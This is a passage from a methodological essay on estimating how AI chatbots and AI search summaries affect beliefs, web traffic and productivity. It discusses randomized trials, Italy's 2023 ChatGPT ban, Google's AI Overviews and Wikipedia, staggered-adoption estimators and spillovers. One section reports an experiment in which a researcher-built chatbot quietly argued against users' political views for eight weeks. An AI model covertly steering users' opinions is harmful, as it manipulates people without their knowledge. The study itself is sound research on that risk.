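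To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. Suppose 70% of people who get free access to a chatbot use it, compared with 30% of a control group who find one on their own, and belief in a false claim differs between the groups by 0.02 standard deviations. The difference in use is 40 percentage points, so the effect is 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05 standard deviations among the people who used a chatbot because of the offer. This estimate doesn't apply to the 30% who would have used one anyway or the 30% who ignored the offer.

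Dittmar did the same division with distance from Mainz. Both calculations require an exclusion assumption, which here means that the offer affects beliefs only by changing who uses the chatbot. A coin flip is a much better instrument than distance, but the assumption can still fail, for example if students who are told they may not use AI feel cheated and make less effort.

In the student trial, AI use differed between the groups by 67 percentage points, so the effect of 0.27 becomes 0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 0.40 standard deviations. The 67 points come from the logs of the accounts the researchers provided, and those logs don't include any secret AI use in the other group. By the students' own reports, the difference was only 60 points, which would make the effect 0.45.

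A college deciding whether to allow AI needs the smaller, intention-to-treat figure because it can't make students use AI. The larger figure would be more useful to a student deciding whether to open ChatGPT.

### How many people a trial needs

Effects on belief in ordinary life are probably small, and small effects take very large samples to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

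n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning that the trial would detect the effect four times out of five. For an effect of 0.05, the trial needs 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group.

| True difference between the groups, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
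|---|---|
| 0.27 | 215 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |

The last row is the example with free access. If a chatbot changes its users' beliefs by 0.05 and the share of people using it differs by 40 percentage points between the groups, the groups' average beliefs differ by only 0.02. The trial therefore needs about six times as many people as one in which everybody complies.

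By this formula, the student trial, with about 105 people per group, was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.27, although adjusting for grades and earlier test scores will have helped. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant, so the true gain from AI may well be below 0.27.

Asking people about their beliefs before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. If the correlation between their first and second answers is r, the formula's result is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 6,300 to about 2,300.

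Clicks are easier to study than beliefs because each person provides many observations. Agarwal and Sen calculated from their pilots that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

One long trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), measured political attitudes. The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) when related subjects came up. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

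Eight weeks with the persuasive version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% range from about 0 to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a hypothetical vote about basic income, the shift was 1 percentage point after the eight weeks and 21 points after the single conversation.

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of opportunity, since basic income came up at least once for only 60% of the people with the persuasive chatbot. But dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.06 among those people, which is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of the gap therefore seems to exist because a few passing remarks persuade less than a sustained argument. Many people had also heard the remarks only in the last three weeks, after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the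 service to make the subject come up more often.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the same were true here, the effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the eight-week effect.

The trial is strong evidence that multiplying a survey experiment's result by the number of chatbot users would greatly exaggerate the effect a quietly biased chatbot could have in two months. It does not estimate the effect of having a chatbot rather than not having one, because every participant had one. An ordinary chatbot could change what its users know about many subjects without arguing for anything.

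### Telling newspaper readers about AI images

Learning what AI can do may also change people's beliefs. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. In one, readers tried to pick out AI-generated images, and in the other, they tried to work out where photographs had been taken.

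The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news sources, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.05. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), put the fall in trust at 0.1. Readers who took the AI quiz nevertheless visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more over the next few days, and the share still subscribed after five months was 1.1 percentage points higher. Using visits to measure trust would therefore have wrongly suggested that trust rose. Campante and colleagues suggest that a fairly reliable newspaper becomes more valuable to readers when they trust everything else even less.

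The two quizzes differed in difficulty as well as subject. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other, so some of the effect may come from doing badly rather than from the quiz's subject. Readers who found the photograph quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

The change in concern does not seem to have lasted. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found a difference of −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly −0.13 to 0.10. The higher subscription rate may therefore have lasted longer than the concern that caused it, perhaps because readers had formed a habit, though the survey covered a different sample.

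The newspaper and the researchers have since run a much larger trial. AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes emails to about 150,000 subscribers in autumn 2025, encouraging them to look at material on AI fakes. A trial with 75,000 people in each of two groups could detect a difference of about 0.014 standard deviations. This sensitivity helps because many people ignore emails, which dilutes the effect. The listed outcomes are reading and subscriptions, not beliefs.

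### Paying people to stop

Most people who want a chatbot already have one, so researchers may learn more by taking it away. Economists did this earlier with Facebook and Instagram, including before the 2020 American election. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

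Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people reported meeting others more often. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. This could also make people better or worse informed, depending on whom they ask, but the reported outcomes don't include what people knew or believed.

Participants had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which excluded the people who depend on it most. A French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (AEA RCT Registry), asks people how much they would want to be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week. Answers like these would help researchers judge whom a given payment leaves out.

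Another difficulty is that someone who has promised to give up ChatGPT can switch to Claude. To prevent switching, Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty AI assistants. Agarwal and Sen blocked no chatbots, and did not need to, because they were studying one feature of Google. They asked whether people had moved their browsing to another browser or device, and found no difference between the two main groups. A trial meant to measure the effect of AI as a whole has to record the use of every common system. If it records only one, researchers may count people who switched as people who stopped, and so underestimate the effect of use.

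Attrition, the loss of participants during a trial, can undo random assignment when different kinds of people leave each group. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to stop for a day, partly so that both groups would face a similar demand. Even so, 76% of the two-week group answered a survey two weeks after the trial, compared with 66% of the control group. The effect on loneliness in that survey was 0.16 standard deviations.

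In the worst case, the difference in response rates could account for the entire later result. Matching the control group's response rate would mean removing about 14% of the two-week group's answers. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and those answers came from the least lonely people, removing them would raise the group's average by about 0.26 standard deviations, more than enough to cancel the effect. The real bias is probably much smaller, and the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but the later result is less certain than its p-value of 0.016 suggests.

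The best way to deal with dropout is to keep it low from the start. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 204 of the 211 came back. So many of Agarwal and Sen's participants dropped out because of AI Mode that the researchers treated the AI Mode group's results as exploratory. Some of those who left installed other extensions to get round it.

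### Trials around the 2026 elections

No published trial has yet given people an ordinary chatbot, or had them go without one, for several weeks and then measured their beliefs about public affairs. A trial in Benin may be the first. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a plan to assign about 3,000 university students to three equal groups around the presidential election of April 12. One group gets a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, another gets that chatbot and a fact-checking one, and the third gets neither. The researchers cover the cost and encourage use with quizzes that pay for correct answers. The outcomes include political knowledge, beliefs, turnout and choice of candidate.

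The treatment was due to run from April 2 to May 15, so any effect on votes had only ten days to develop. The trial runs until June 2027, and its results have not appeared. With 1,000 people per group, it can reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier answers. If the encouragement raises chatbot use by 50 percentage points, that corresponds to an effect of 0.25 standard deviations among the students who used the chatbot because of it, which is far larger than the effect of the eight weeks of quiet persuasion in America. The trial could therefore find no significant effect even if there were a real one. The quizzes could also contribute to any difference between the groups, because they may teach students something and the control group does not take them.

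The other election trial is closer to a survey experiment. University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes brief AI conversations on WhatsApp, around the October vote, with Brazilians who distrusted their country's electoral institutions. The conversations are meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and increase trust. It too has no published results, and it would measure the effect of purpose-built conversations rather than what Brazilians learn from the chatbots they already use.

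Cost is one reason nobody has run a long abstention trial on beliefs. At $40 a week, paying 6,300 people to give up AI for eight weeks would cost about $2 million, not counting any payment to a control group. If researchers also asked about beliefs beforehand, and the answers were as stable as in the earlier example, they would need only 2,300 people, costing about $740,000.

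## Bans, launches and staggered rollouts as natural experiments

Paying thousands of people to give up AI is expensive, but governments and companies sometimes change a whole country's access to it. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. Researchers can compare Italians in those weeks with people in countries that kept ChatGPT. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, although nobody assigned access at random.

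An event is usable only if its timing is unrelated to the outcome being studied. The Italian authority acted out of concern about personal data, so its ban meets this condition for a study of how much work people got done. If a government banned chatbots because false beliefs were spreading, beliefs would already have been changing before the ban, and a researcher could mistake the rest of that change for the ban's effect. The event also has to change people's exposure substantially, which rules out a ban that most users evade. Finally, it must not affect the comparison group. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 changed exposure enormously, but it reached most countries at once, so researchers have had to look for comparison groups among websites, topics or people that it affected less.

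### Italy's ban and the programmers

Most studies of the ban use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

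"Output" here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The ban halved this share among Italians, lowering it by 1.2 percentage points. But only about 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over the two days. Its 95% range runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Total GitHub activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

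Italians also looked for ways round the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9% that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost time setting up these tools and then worked as before.

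A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group and covered four working days before and after the ban. The new outcome was whether a person did any productive work on a given day. About 23% did, and the ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Less experienced Italians may have done slightly more work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. However, Italians were about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or request.

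Both findings can be true. Developers who lose ChatGPT might keep writing code but delay their releases by a few days, so releases could halve while the share of people at work stayed the same. But the two papers are not independent, and the later one deserves more weight because it has far more data and an outcome measure that fluctuates less.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, looked at a longer period and found a moderate fall.

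| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the ban covered | First 2 working days | First 4 working days | All 4 weeks |
| Outcome | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes |
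| Effect of the ban | −50%, among users with an organisation | +3%, not significant | −6.4% |

The 6.4% fall is statistically significant and came mostly from newer users, whose productivity fell by 15.2%. This is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for less experienced users. Bonabi and colleagues also found a fall in the first week, when the two studies cover the same days, so the length of the study doesn't explain the conflict. However, unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, they measured how much people produced rather than whether they produced anything, and they drew the line between new and experienced users in a different place.

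Because Italy lifted the ban, researchers can check whether an effect disappears when ChatGPT comes back. The effect on productivity did, since productivity after the ban was within 1% of its earlier level. Knowledge sharing, which Bonabi and colleagues measured by counting code reviews, issues and discussions, doesn't fit this pattern. It hardly changed during the ban but was 9.6% higher in the weeks after the ban than in the weeks before it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this increase to ChatGPT access, but Italians had access in both periods, so access alone can't explain it. They suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others, but it should have saved them just as much time before the ban.

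The studies also differ on which other AI tools Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say they were released in Europe only later, Claude in May 2024 and Bard in July 2023. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working throughout. To check whether VPNs had distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues analyzed the first week of the ban separately, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. Evading the ban with a VPN would normally make the measured effect too small, so it can't explain why they found one.

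### Why four weeks without ChatGPT reveal little about belief

Italy's ban on ChatGPT immediately affected programmers who used it every day, but beliefs change more slowly, and people keep what they have already learned from a chatbot. The ban also removed only direct exposure, so Italians could still read articles that people abroad had written with ChatGPT.

A rough calculation shows how small an effect on national opinion would have been. Suppose 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT in spring 2023, a third of them got around the ban, and four weeks without it changed the other users' belief in some claim by 0.05 standard deviations. These numbers are invented but plausible. The average belief among all adults would change by 0.10 × 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.003 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula for field experiments, a survey would need about 1.4 million people in each country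 to detect that.

Even with such a survey, the ban could have changed beliefs in other ways. It put the dangers of AI on front pages, which may have affected what Italians thought of chatbots whether or not they used one. People who installed a VPN to reach ChatGPT could also use it to reach other websites.

The closest evidence of an effect on public information comes from finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The comparison is useful because news about a company reaches both groups. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell shares also widened, which often happens when some traders fear that others know more than they do. Investors may therefore have had less information, but neither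 result measures what they believed.

### AI Overviews and Wikipedia in other languages

Google introduced AI Overviews in stages, which gives researchers a longer period to study than the ban did. It began testing them on some American searches on March 22, 2024, gave them to all American users on May 15, and extended them to six more countries, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil, on August 15. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this schedule to study Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). In the April version, they compared 52,262 English articles with articles on the same subjects in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers mostly did not have the feature yet. Their data end on August 14, the day before the expansion.

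Comparing Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages holds the subject constant. If a singer dies, readers look up the singer in every language, so the difference-in-differences removes much of the jump in views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that Google's AI Overviews reduced views of each English article by an average of 220 a day, or about 15%.

This figure depends heavily on how it is calculated, because English articles had nearly ten times as many readers as those in the other four languages, and readership fell in all five. The table combines the four comparison languages using the averages reported for each.

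| | Daily views per article before March 22 | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| The other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Subtracting the changes in views gives −242 + 21 = −221, which is 15% of 1,458. This assumes that without Overviews, an English article would have lost 21 views a day, the same number as an article in the other languages. It seems more natural to assume that it would have lost the same percentage. If people everywhere look things up less in summer, a page with ten times as many readers should lose about ten times as many views. On that assumption, English articles would have kept 86.5% of their views without Overviews. They actually kept 83.4%, so the effect is 83.4 ÷ 86.5 − 1, or about −3.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also got −3.5% from a proportional model they ran as a robustness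 check. A third method, which gave popular articles more weight, produced −8.1%.

They preferred to count views because a publisher's advertising income depends on them. That is a good reason to report the result in views, but not to assume that a large website and a small one would have lost equal numbers of readers. Their selection of articles adds to the problem. An article qualified if it had been among the 1,000 most viewed in one of the five languages on at least one day before the test began. Many articles reach such a list because of a news event and then lose readers regardless of what Google does, and the most popular English pages have the most views to lose.

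Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan later rewrote the study. They now measure visits from search engines, use a proportional model throughout, and compare English Wikipedia with the German and French editions. They estimate that search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. They calculate that this amounts to a loss of about 100 million visits a month, or 1.2 billion a year. The April version implied a loss of 4.2 billion page views a year, but it counted all views, not just those from search, and covered different articles.

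The 5% probably understates the effect on people who saw Overviews. Wikipedia's public figures for each article don't show where readers live, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If Overviews affected only American readers, a fall of 5.1% overall would mean a fall of 5.1 ÷ 0.40, or about 13%, among Americans. The true figure is probably lower, because readers in Britain and India also had Overviews for the last few months of the study. Still, 13% is fairly close to the 16% fall in clicks per search that Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies.

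The estimate also depends on the comparison language. With Japanese, the revised method gives a fall of 16.5%, three times as large as with German or French. The Japanese comparison stops in July 2024, while the others continue to December. This may explain some of the gap, but Google extended Overviews to more English speakers in August, which should have made the estimates for the longer period larger. Visits to the Japanese edition probably held up better that spring than visits to the German and French editions, for reasons unrelated to Overviews.

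### Looking for a comparison group after ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT had no staged rollout comparable to that of Overviews, so Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared articles within English Wikipedia. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and asked it to write an encyclopaedia entry for each. A program then scored how close each entry was in meaning to the real article. They classed articles that scored above the median as similar and used the rest as the comparison group. The idea is that people have less reason to open a Wikipedia article if ChatGPT can produce much the same text.

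After the launch, monthly views of similar articles during their first six months fell by about 29,000 relative to those of dissimilar articles. The estimate for edits was also negative, but not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The gap opened because readership of dissimilar articles rose while readership of similar articles hardly changed, although the abstract describes this as a "greater decline" for similar articles. Readership of similar articles might have risen too if ChatGPT had not taken some of their readers. Or 2023 may simply have had bigger news stories. GPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, so it could not write accurately about a later war or film, and articles on such subjects will often have counted as dissimilar. The analysis also looks at recent articles in each month, so it compares the new articles of 2022 with a largely different set from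 2023.

The dissimilar articles were also partly exposed to ChatGPT. It may have helped editors improve them, or led readers to check Wikipedia for what it could not answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method then measures only the difference between the effects on the two groups. If ChatGPT raised views of dissimilar articles by 20,000 and lowered views of similar ones by 9,000, they would get the same 29,000. They also cite an earlier study that found no significant drop in activity on Wikipedia as a whole.

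The evidence for substitution is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Bonabi and colleagues' summary, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that Stack Overflow received fewer questions after ChatGPT's launch, while activity on the discussion site Reddit did not fall. Reddit's users also had ChatGPT, so they are not an unexposed group. If ChatGPT drew some of them away, the comparison would understate the loss at Stack Overflow. On the other hand, Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because too few were correct, and its rules may have put some contributors off.

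Programmers could post fewer questions without knowing less if ChatGPT was answering the easy ones. Consistent with this, Bonabi and colleagues cite another study, of an unnamed question-and-answer site, in which people asked more complex questions after ChatGPT's launch.

### People who adopt chatbots at different dates

Another approach is to follow individuals. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used records of everything a panel of households opened on their desktop computers in 2022 and 2023. They counted a household as an adopter once it had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks, and found 2,041 adopters. They compared households that had adopted with those that had not yet done so.

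Search engine use fell gradually and was more than 20% lower from about 20 weeks after adoption. Searches for information declined, but searches for a single brand name, which people mostly use to reach its website, did not. Visits to Stack Overflow also fell, which supports the earlier finding with data on individuals, although only 287 households used the site enough to be included. Visits to Wikipedia and Reddit did not change significantly. The Wikipedia result could still be consistent with the 5% fall after AI Overviews, because a chatbot in a separate window may replace fewer visits than a summary above the link, and 1,634 households may be too few to detect a fall of that size.

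Households that adopt later are a better comparison group than households that never adopt, because they are more like the early adopters. But they may have used ChatGPT before they were counted as adopters. Someone who tried it every other week would not have counted, and the panel doesn't record what people did on their phones.

People also chose when to start using ChatGPT. A student might start while working on a difficult essay, search heavily that week, and search less once the essay was finished. The requirement of three weeks in a row makes this more likely, because it selects periods of heavy computer use. Renault and colleagues found a similar problem in the study of scientists' output. Padilla and colleagues adjust for how much each household used email, shopping and news sites, which should remove some of the problem. A decline in searches that builds up over 20 weeks also looks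 more like a changing habit than the end of one essay.

Studies with staggered adoption can give wrong estimates even when people adopt at random dates. Suppose two groups take the same quiz every month, and both score 10 without a chatbot. The early group adopts the chatbot in month 2, and its score rises to 12 that month and to 16 in month 3 as people learn to use it. The late group adopts in month 3, and its score rises to 12.

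| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late adopters | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between months 2 and 3, the late group's score rises by 2 and the early group's by 4. A researcher who uses the early group as the control for the late group estimates an effect of 2 − 4 = −2. The chatbot appears to lower scores, although every true effect is positive. This comparison wrongly treats the growth in the early group's effect as the trend the late group would have followed without the chatbot.

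The standard regression, two-way fixed effects, makes this comparison automatically, though few researchers would make it on purpose. It adjusts for each group's usual level and for each month. With these numbers, it averages the −2 with the +2 from the valid comparison between months 1 and 2, which gives an estimate of zero. The true average effect is (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

Econometricians have developed estimators that avoid the error. Callaway and Sant'Anna's (2021) method calculates a separate effect for each adoption date and each later period, using only people who have not yet adopted or never do as controls. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) compare people who have just adopted with people who remain unexposed over the same two periods. In the example, both methods would give the +2 for month 2 but no estimate for month 3, because everyone has a chatbot by then. With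 a third group that never adopted, both could also estimate the late group's gain of 2 in month 3. Only Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would also give the early group's gain of 6, because the other measures effects only at the time people adopt.

In the household panel, later adopters are the controls for earlier ones, which is the safe direction for the comparison. The direction matters there because the effect on searching grew for months, as in the example. Studies of the Italian ban or the American launch of Overviews avoid the problem as long as everyone in the exposed group gains or loses access on the same date. None of these estimators corrects for people's reasons for adopting when they did.

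### What a check of earlier trends can establish

Researchers usually judge whether the parallel-trends assumption is plausible by testing whether the two groups changed in parallel before the event. Finding that they were already moving apart casts doubt on the design. Parallel trends make the assumption more plausible, but the test doesn't cover the period after the event. For example, Google could have changed its English rankings in the same week it launched Overviews, and the earlier trends would still have been parallel.

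The test can also miss a trend that matters. In the April version of the Wikipedia study, the gap between English and the other languages was changing by −0.50 views a day before the launch, with a p-value of 0.068. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan called this small and found no evidence of a meaningful divergence. But the midpoints of the periods before and after the launch are 146 days apart. If the trend had continued, it would have produced a difference of about 73 views (0.50 × 146), a third of the estimated effect. The 95% range for the trend extends to about one view a day, which would account for two-thirds of the effect. Another version of their test gave a slope of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the direction of the trend is unclear.

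The Italian ban is a similar case. Bonabi and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between Italian and other developers in any of the eight weeks before the ban. Yet Italians' relative productivity was 6% to 7% higher in the first two of those weeks than in the last. If the ban period is compared with only the four weeks before it, their weekly figures give a fall of about 4% instead of the published 6.4%. The ban may still have reduced productivity, but part of the 6.4% comes from a decline that had begun in February.

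It is more useful to ask how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result than whether a trend is significant. Researchers can test this with Honest DiD, a method by Rambachan and Roth (2023) that widens the range around an estimate to allow for such departures. For example, they can allow departures after the event that are half as large as the largest one before it, and check whether the range still excludes zero. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied this to the Japanese comparison, and the range stayed below zero for departures up to that size. They also extended the earlier trend in a straight line, which explained only about 6% of the fall.

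The Japanese comparison therefore passed several checks, but its estimate is three times as large as the German and French ones. Such checks can support the claim that English Wikipedia lost visits, but they can't show which language best represents what would have happened to it otherwise.

### Using the same events to study belief

Nearly all the outcomes in these studies are traffic or contributions: searches, page views, questions, edits and code. Researchers chose them because websites automatically record them every day for all users. No comparable record exists of what people believe, and researchers can't go back and survey Italians during the April 2023 ChatGPT ban. They can measure an event's effect on belief only if a survey was already running when it happened.

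The most useful data would come from a panel that asks the same people the same factual questions every month, in several countries, and records the date and place of each answer. The panel would need to include some questions that AI systems answer and some that they don't. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Google launches a new kind of summary in the United States, and Americans' scores then rise by 4 points on questions for which it shows a summary and by 1 point on the others. In Germany, which doesn't have the feature yet, scores rise by 2 points on the first set of questions and by 1 point on the second. The extra gain on questions with summaries is 3 points in the United States and 1 point in Germany, so the estimated effect is 2 points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made Americans better informed in general, or that made those particular questions easier everywhere.

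Browsing panels could provide similar evidence about individuals. If the households that Padilla and colleagues studied had also taken a short quiz every few months, researchers could have seen whether people who searched 20% less knew less, knew more or learned the same things from another source. With daily views of each Wikipedia article by country, researchers could compare American and British readership of the same English article in the months when only Americans had Overviews.

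Companies could make the next rollout far more informative with little extra effort. Google started in March 2024 by showing AI Overviews on only some American searches. If a company chose at random which users got a feature first, and let independent researchers survey both groups before everyone had it, the rollout would be a randomised experiment. Researchers would not need to use another language or country as a comparison group.

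## From effects on individuals to effects on a whole public

Even if a company randomised its next rollout, the result would show only how people with the new feature differed from people without it. That difference equals the effect on the public only if the feature doesn't change what people without it know.

Suppose everyone in a country would score 60 on a quiz about public affairs if chatbots did not exist. Half the public now uses them, and these users score 63. Non-users score 58, because they relied on an online forum that has lost many of its contributors to chatbots.

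| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Non-users | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Whole public | 60 | 60.5 | +0.5 |

Users score 5 points higher than non-users, but the public gained only half a point. If people had been randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, the difference between users and non-users would still be 5 points. That difference would correctly measure what one person gains from a chatbot in a country where half the others already have one.

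The 5-point difference also doesn't predict what would happen if everybody used a chatbot. Suppose the forum then closed, and people without the forum or a chatbot would score 54. If the chatbot still added 5 points, everyone would score 59, one point less than before chatbots existed. Each person would still have good reason to keep using theirs, because giving it up would lower their score by 5 points.

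### Four kinds of spillover

Economists use the term "spillover" for an effect on people who were not themselves exposed. In a trial that gives some people a chatbot, the spillovers are the effects on everybody else. The last column of the table shows how much a trial's result is likely to differ from the effect on the public.

| Spillover | Example | Likely error in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Talk between people | A user tells her brother what a chatbot said about vaccines | Too low |
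| AI-written text | A non-user reads an article that a reporter drafted with AI | Too low |
| Loss of contributors | An expert stops answering questions on a forum | Too high, if the chatbot informs its users |
| Responses by media, schools and campaigns | A party answers a rival's persuasive chatbot with its own | Either |

If users in a trial learn enough to gain 4 points, and their friends in the control group gain 2 points from talking to them, the trial will show a gain of only 2. Talk can also weaken an effect, since friends may argue back. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that sharing messages can help or hinder a persuader, depending on who is connected to whom. AI-written articles reach both groups in a trial, so comparing the groups can't detect the articles' influence.

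A trial with a few hundred people is also too small to drive down activity on a forum or make a political party react. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) reports that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within months of ChatGPT's release, and that AI companies also depend on such forums for training data. Chatbot users may therefore eventually share the loss. If both groups in a trial lose equally, the difference between them stays the same even though the whole public is worse informed. Dittmar faced a similar problem when he estimated printing's share of European growth, and had to assume that presses took no growth from cities without them.

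### Randomising communities and shares

One remedy is to randomise whole communities. If researchers gave a chatbot to everyone in some towns and no one in others, the measured effect would include the influence of conversations within each town, but national newspapers and online forums would still reach both sets of towns.

Assigning whole towns to each group, rather than individuals, requires a much larger sample because neighbours resemble each other. Suppose researchers survey 500 people per town, and the correlation between the beliefs of people in the same town is only 0.02. The sample must then be 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, times as large. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, each group would need about 69,000 people from nearly 140 towns, instead of 6,300 people.

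Another design, called randomised saturation, varies the share of people who get the technology. Researchers first assign each community a share at random, then choose at random which of its members to treat. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) analyses designs of this kind. In the invented example that follows, each town has its own forum.

| Share of town given a chatbot | Score with a chatbot | Score without one | Town average |
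|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 64 | 59 | 60.5 |
| 70% | 61 | 56 | 59.5 |

Within each town that has chatbots, people with a chatbot score 5 points higher than people without one. The spillover appears only when a researcher compares people without a chatbot across towns. Their scores fall from 60 to 59 and then to 56. The town average rises at first but ends below its starting point.

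Researchers have used such designs for other policies. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) describes a trial of cash payments in which the chance of receiving money varied between one-third and two-thirds across groups of villages. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) reports that in a programme for farmers, raising the share of participants from about 40% to 60% produced large additional spillovers, but raising it from 60% to 80% produced almost none. A trial in a country where a tenth of people use chatbots may therefore poorly predict the effects in a country where nearly everyone does. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends randomising whole communities to estimate the total effect of giving everyone access, because varying the share of people with access leaves more bias. Varying the share is better for separating the effect on users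 from the spillovers.

A country can also serve as its own comparison group if researchers randomise dates. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly assigned dates. The articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the following week, or 62.7% of one day's normal volume. Harvard reported that discussion "rose by more than 62 percent", but the increase averaged about 9% over the whole week. Harvard also reported that the balance of opinion in these posts could shift by several percentage points.

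Random dates work for outcomes that react quickly and then return to normal, but they work badly for knowledge, because people who learn something in a week with the treatment still know it in the next week without it. Readers' knowledge and views may also be harder to change than their posts. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) measured readers' knowledge and views in four experiments with a major outlet, and its title describes the influence as limited.

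### The EU's ban on Russian state media

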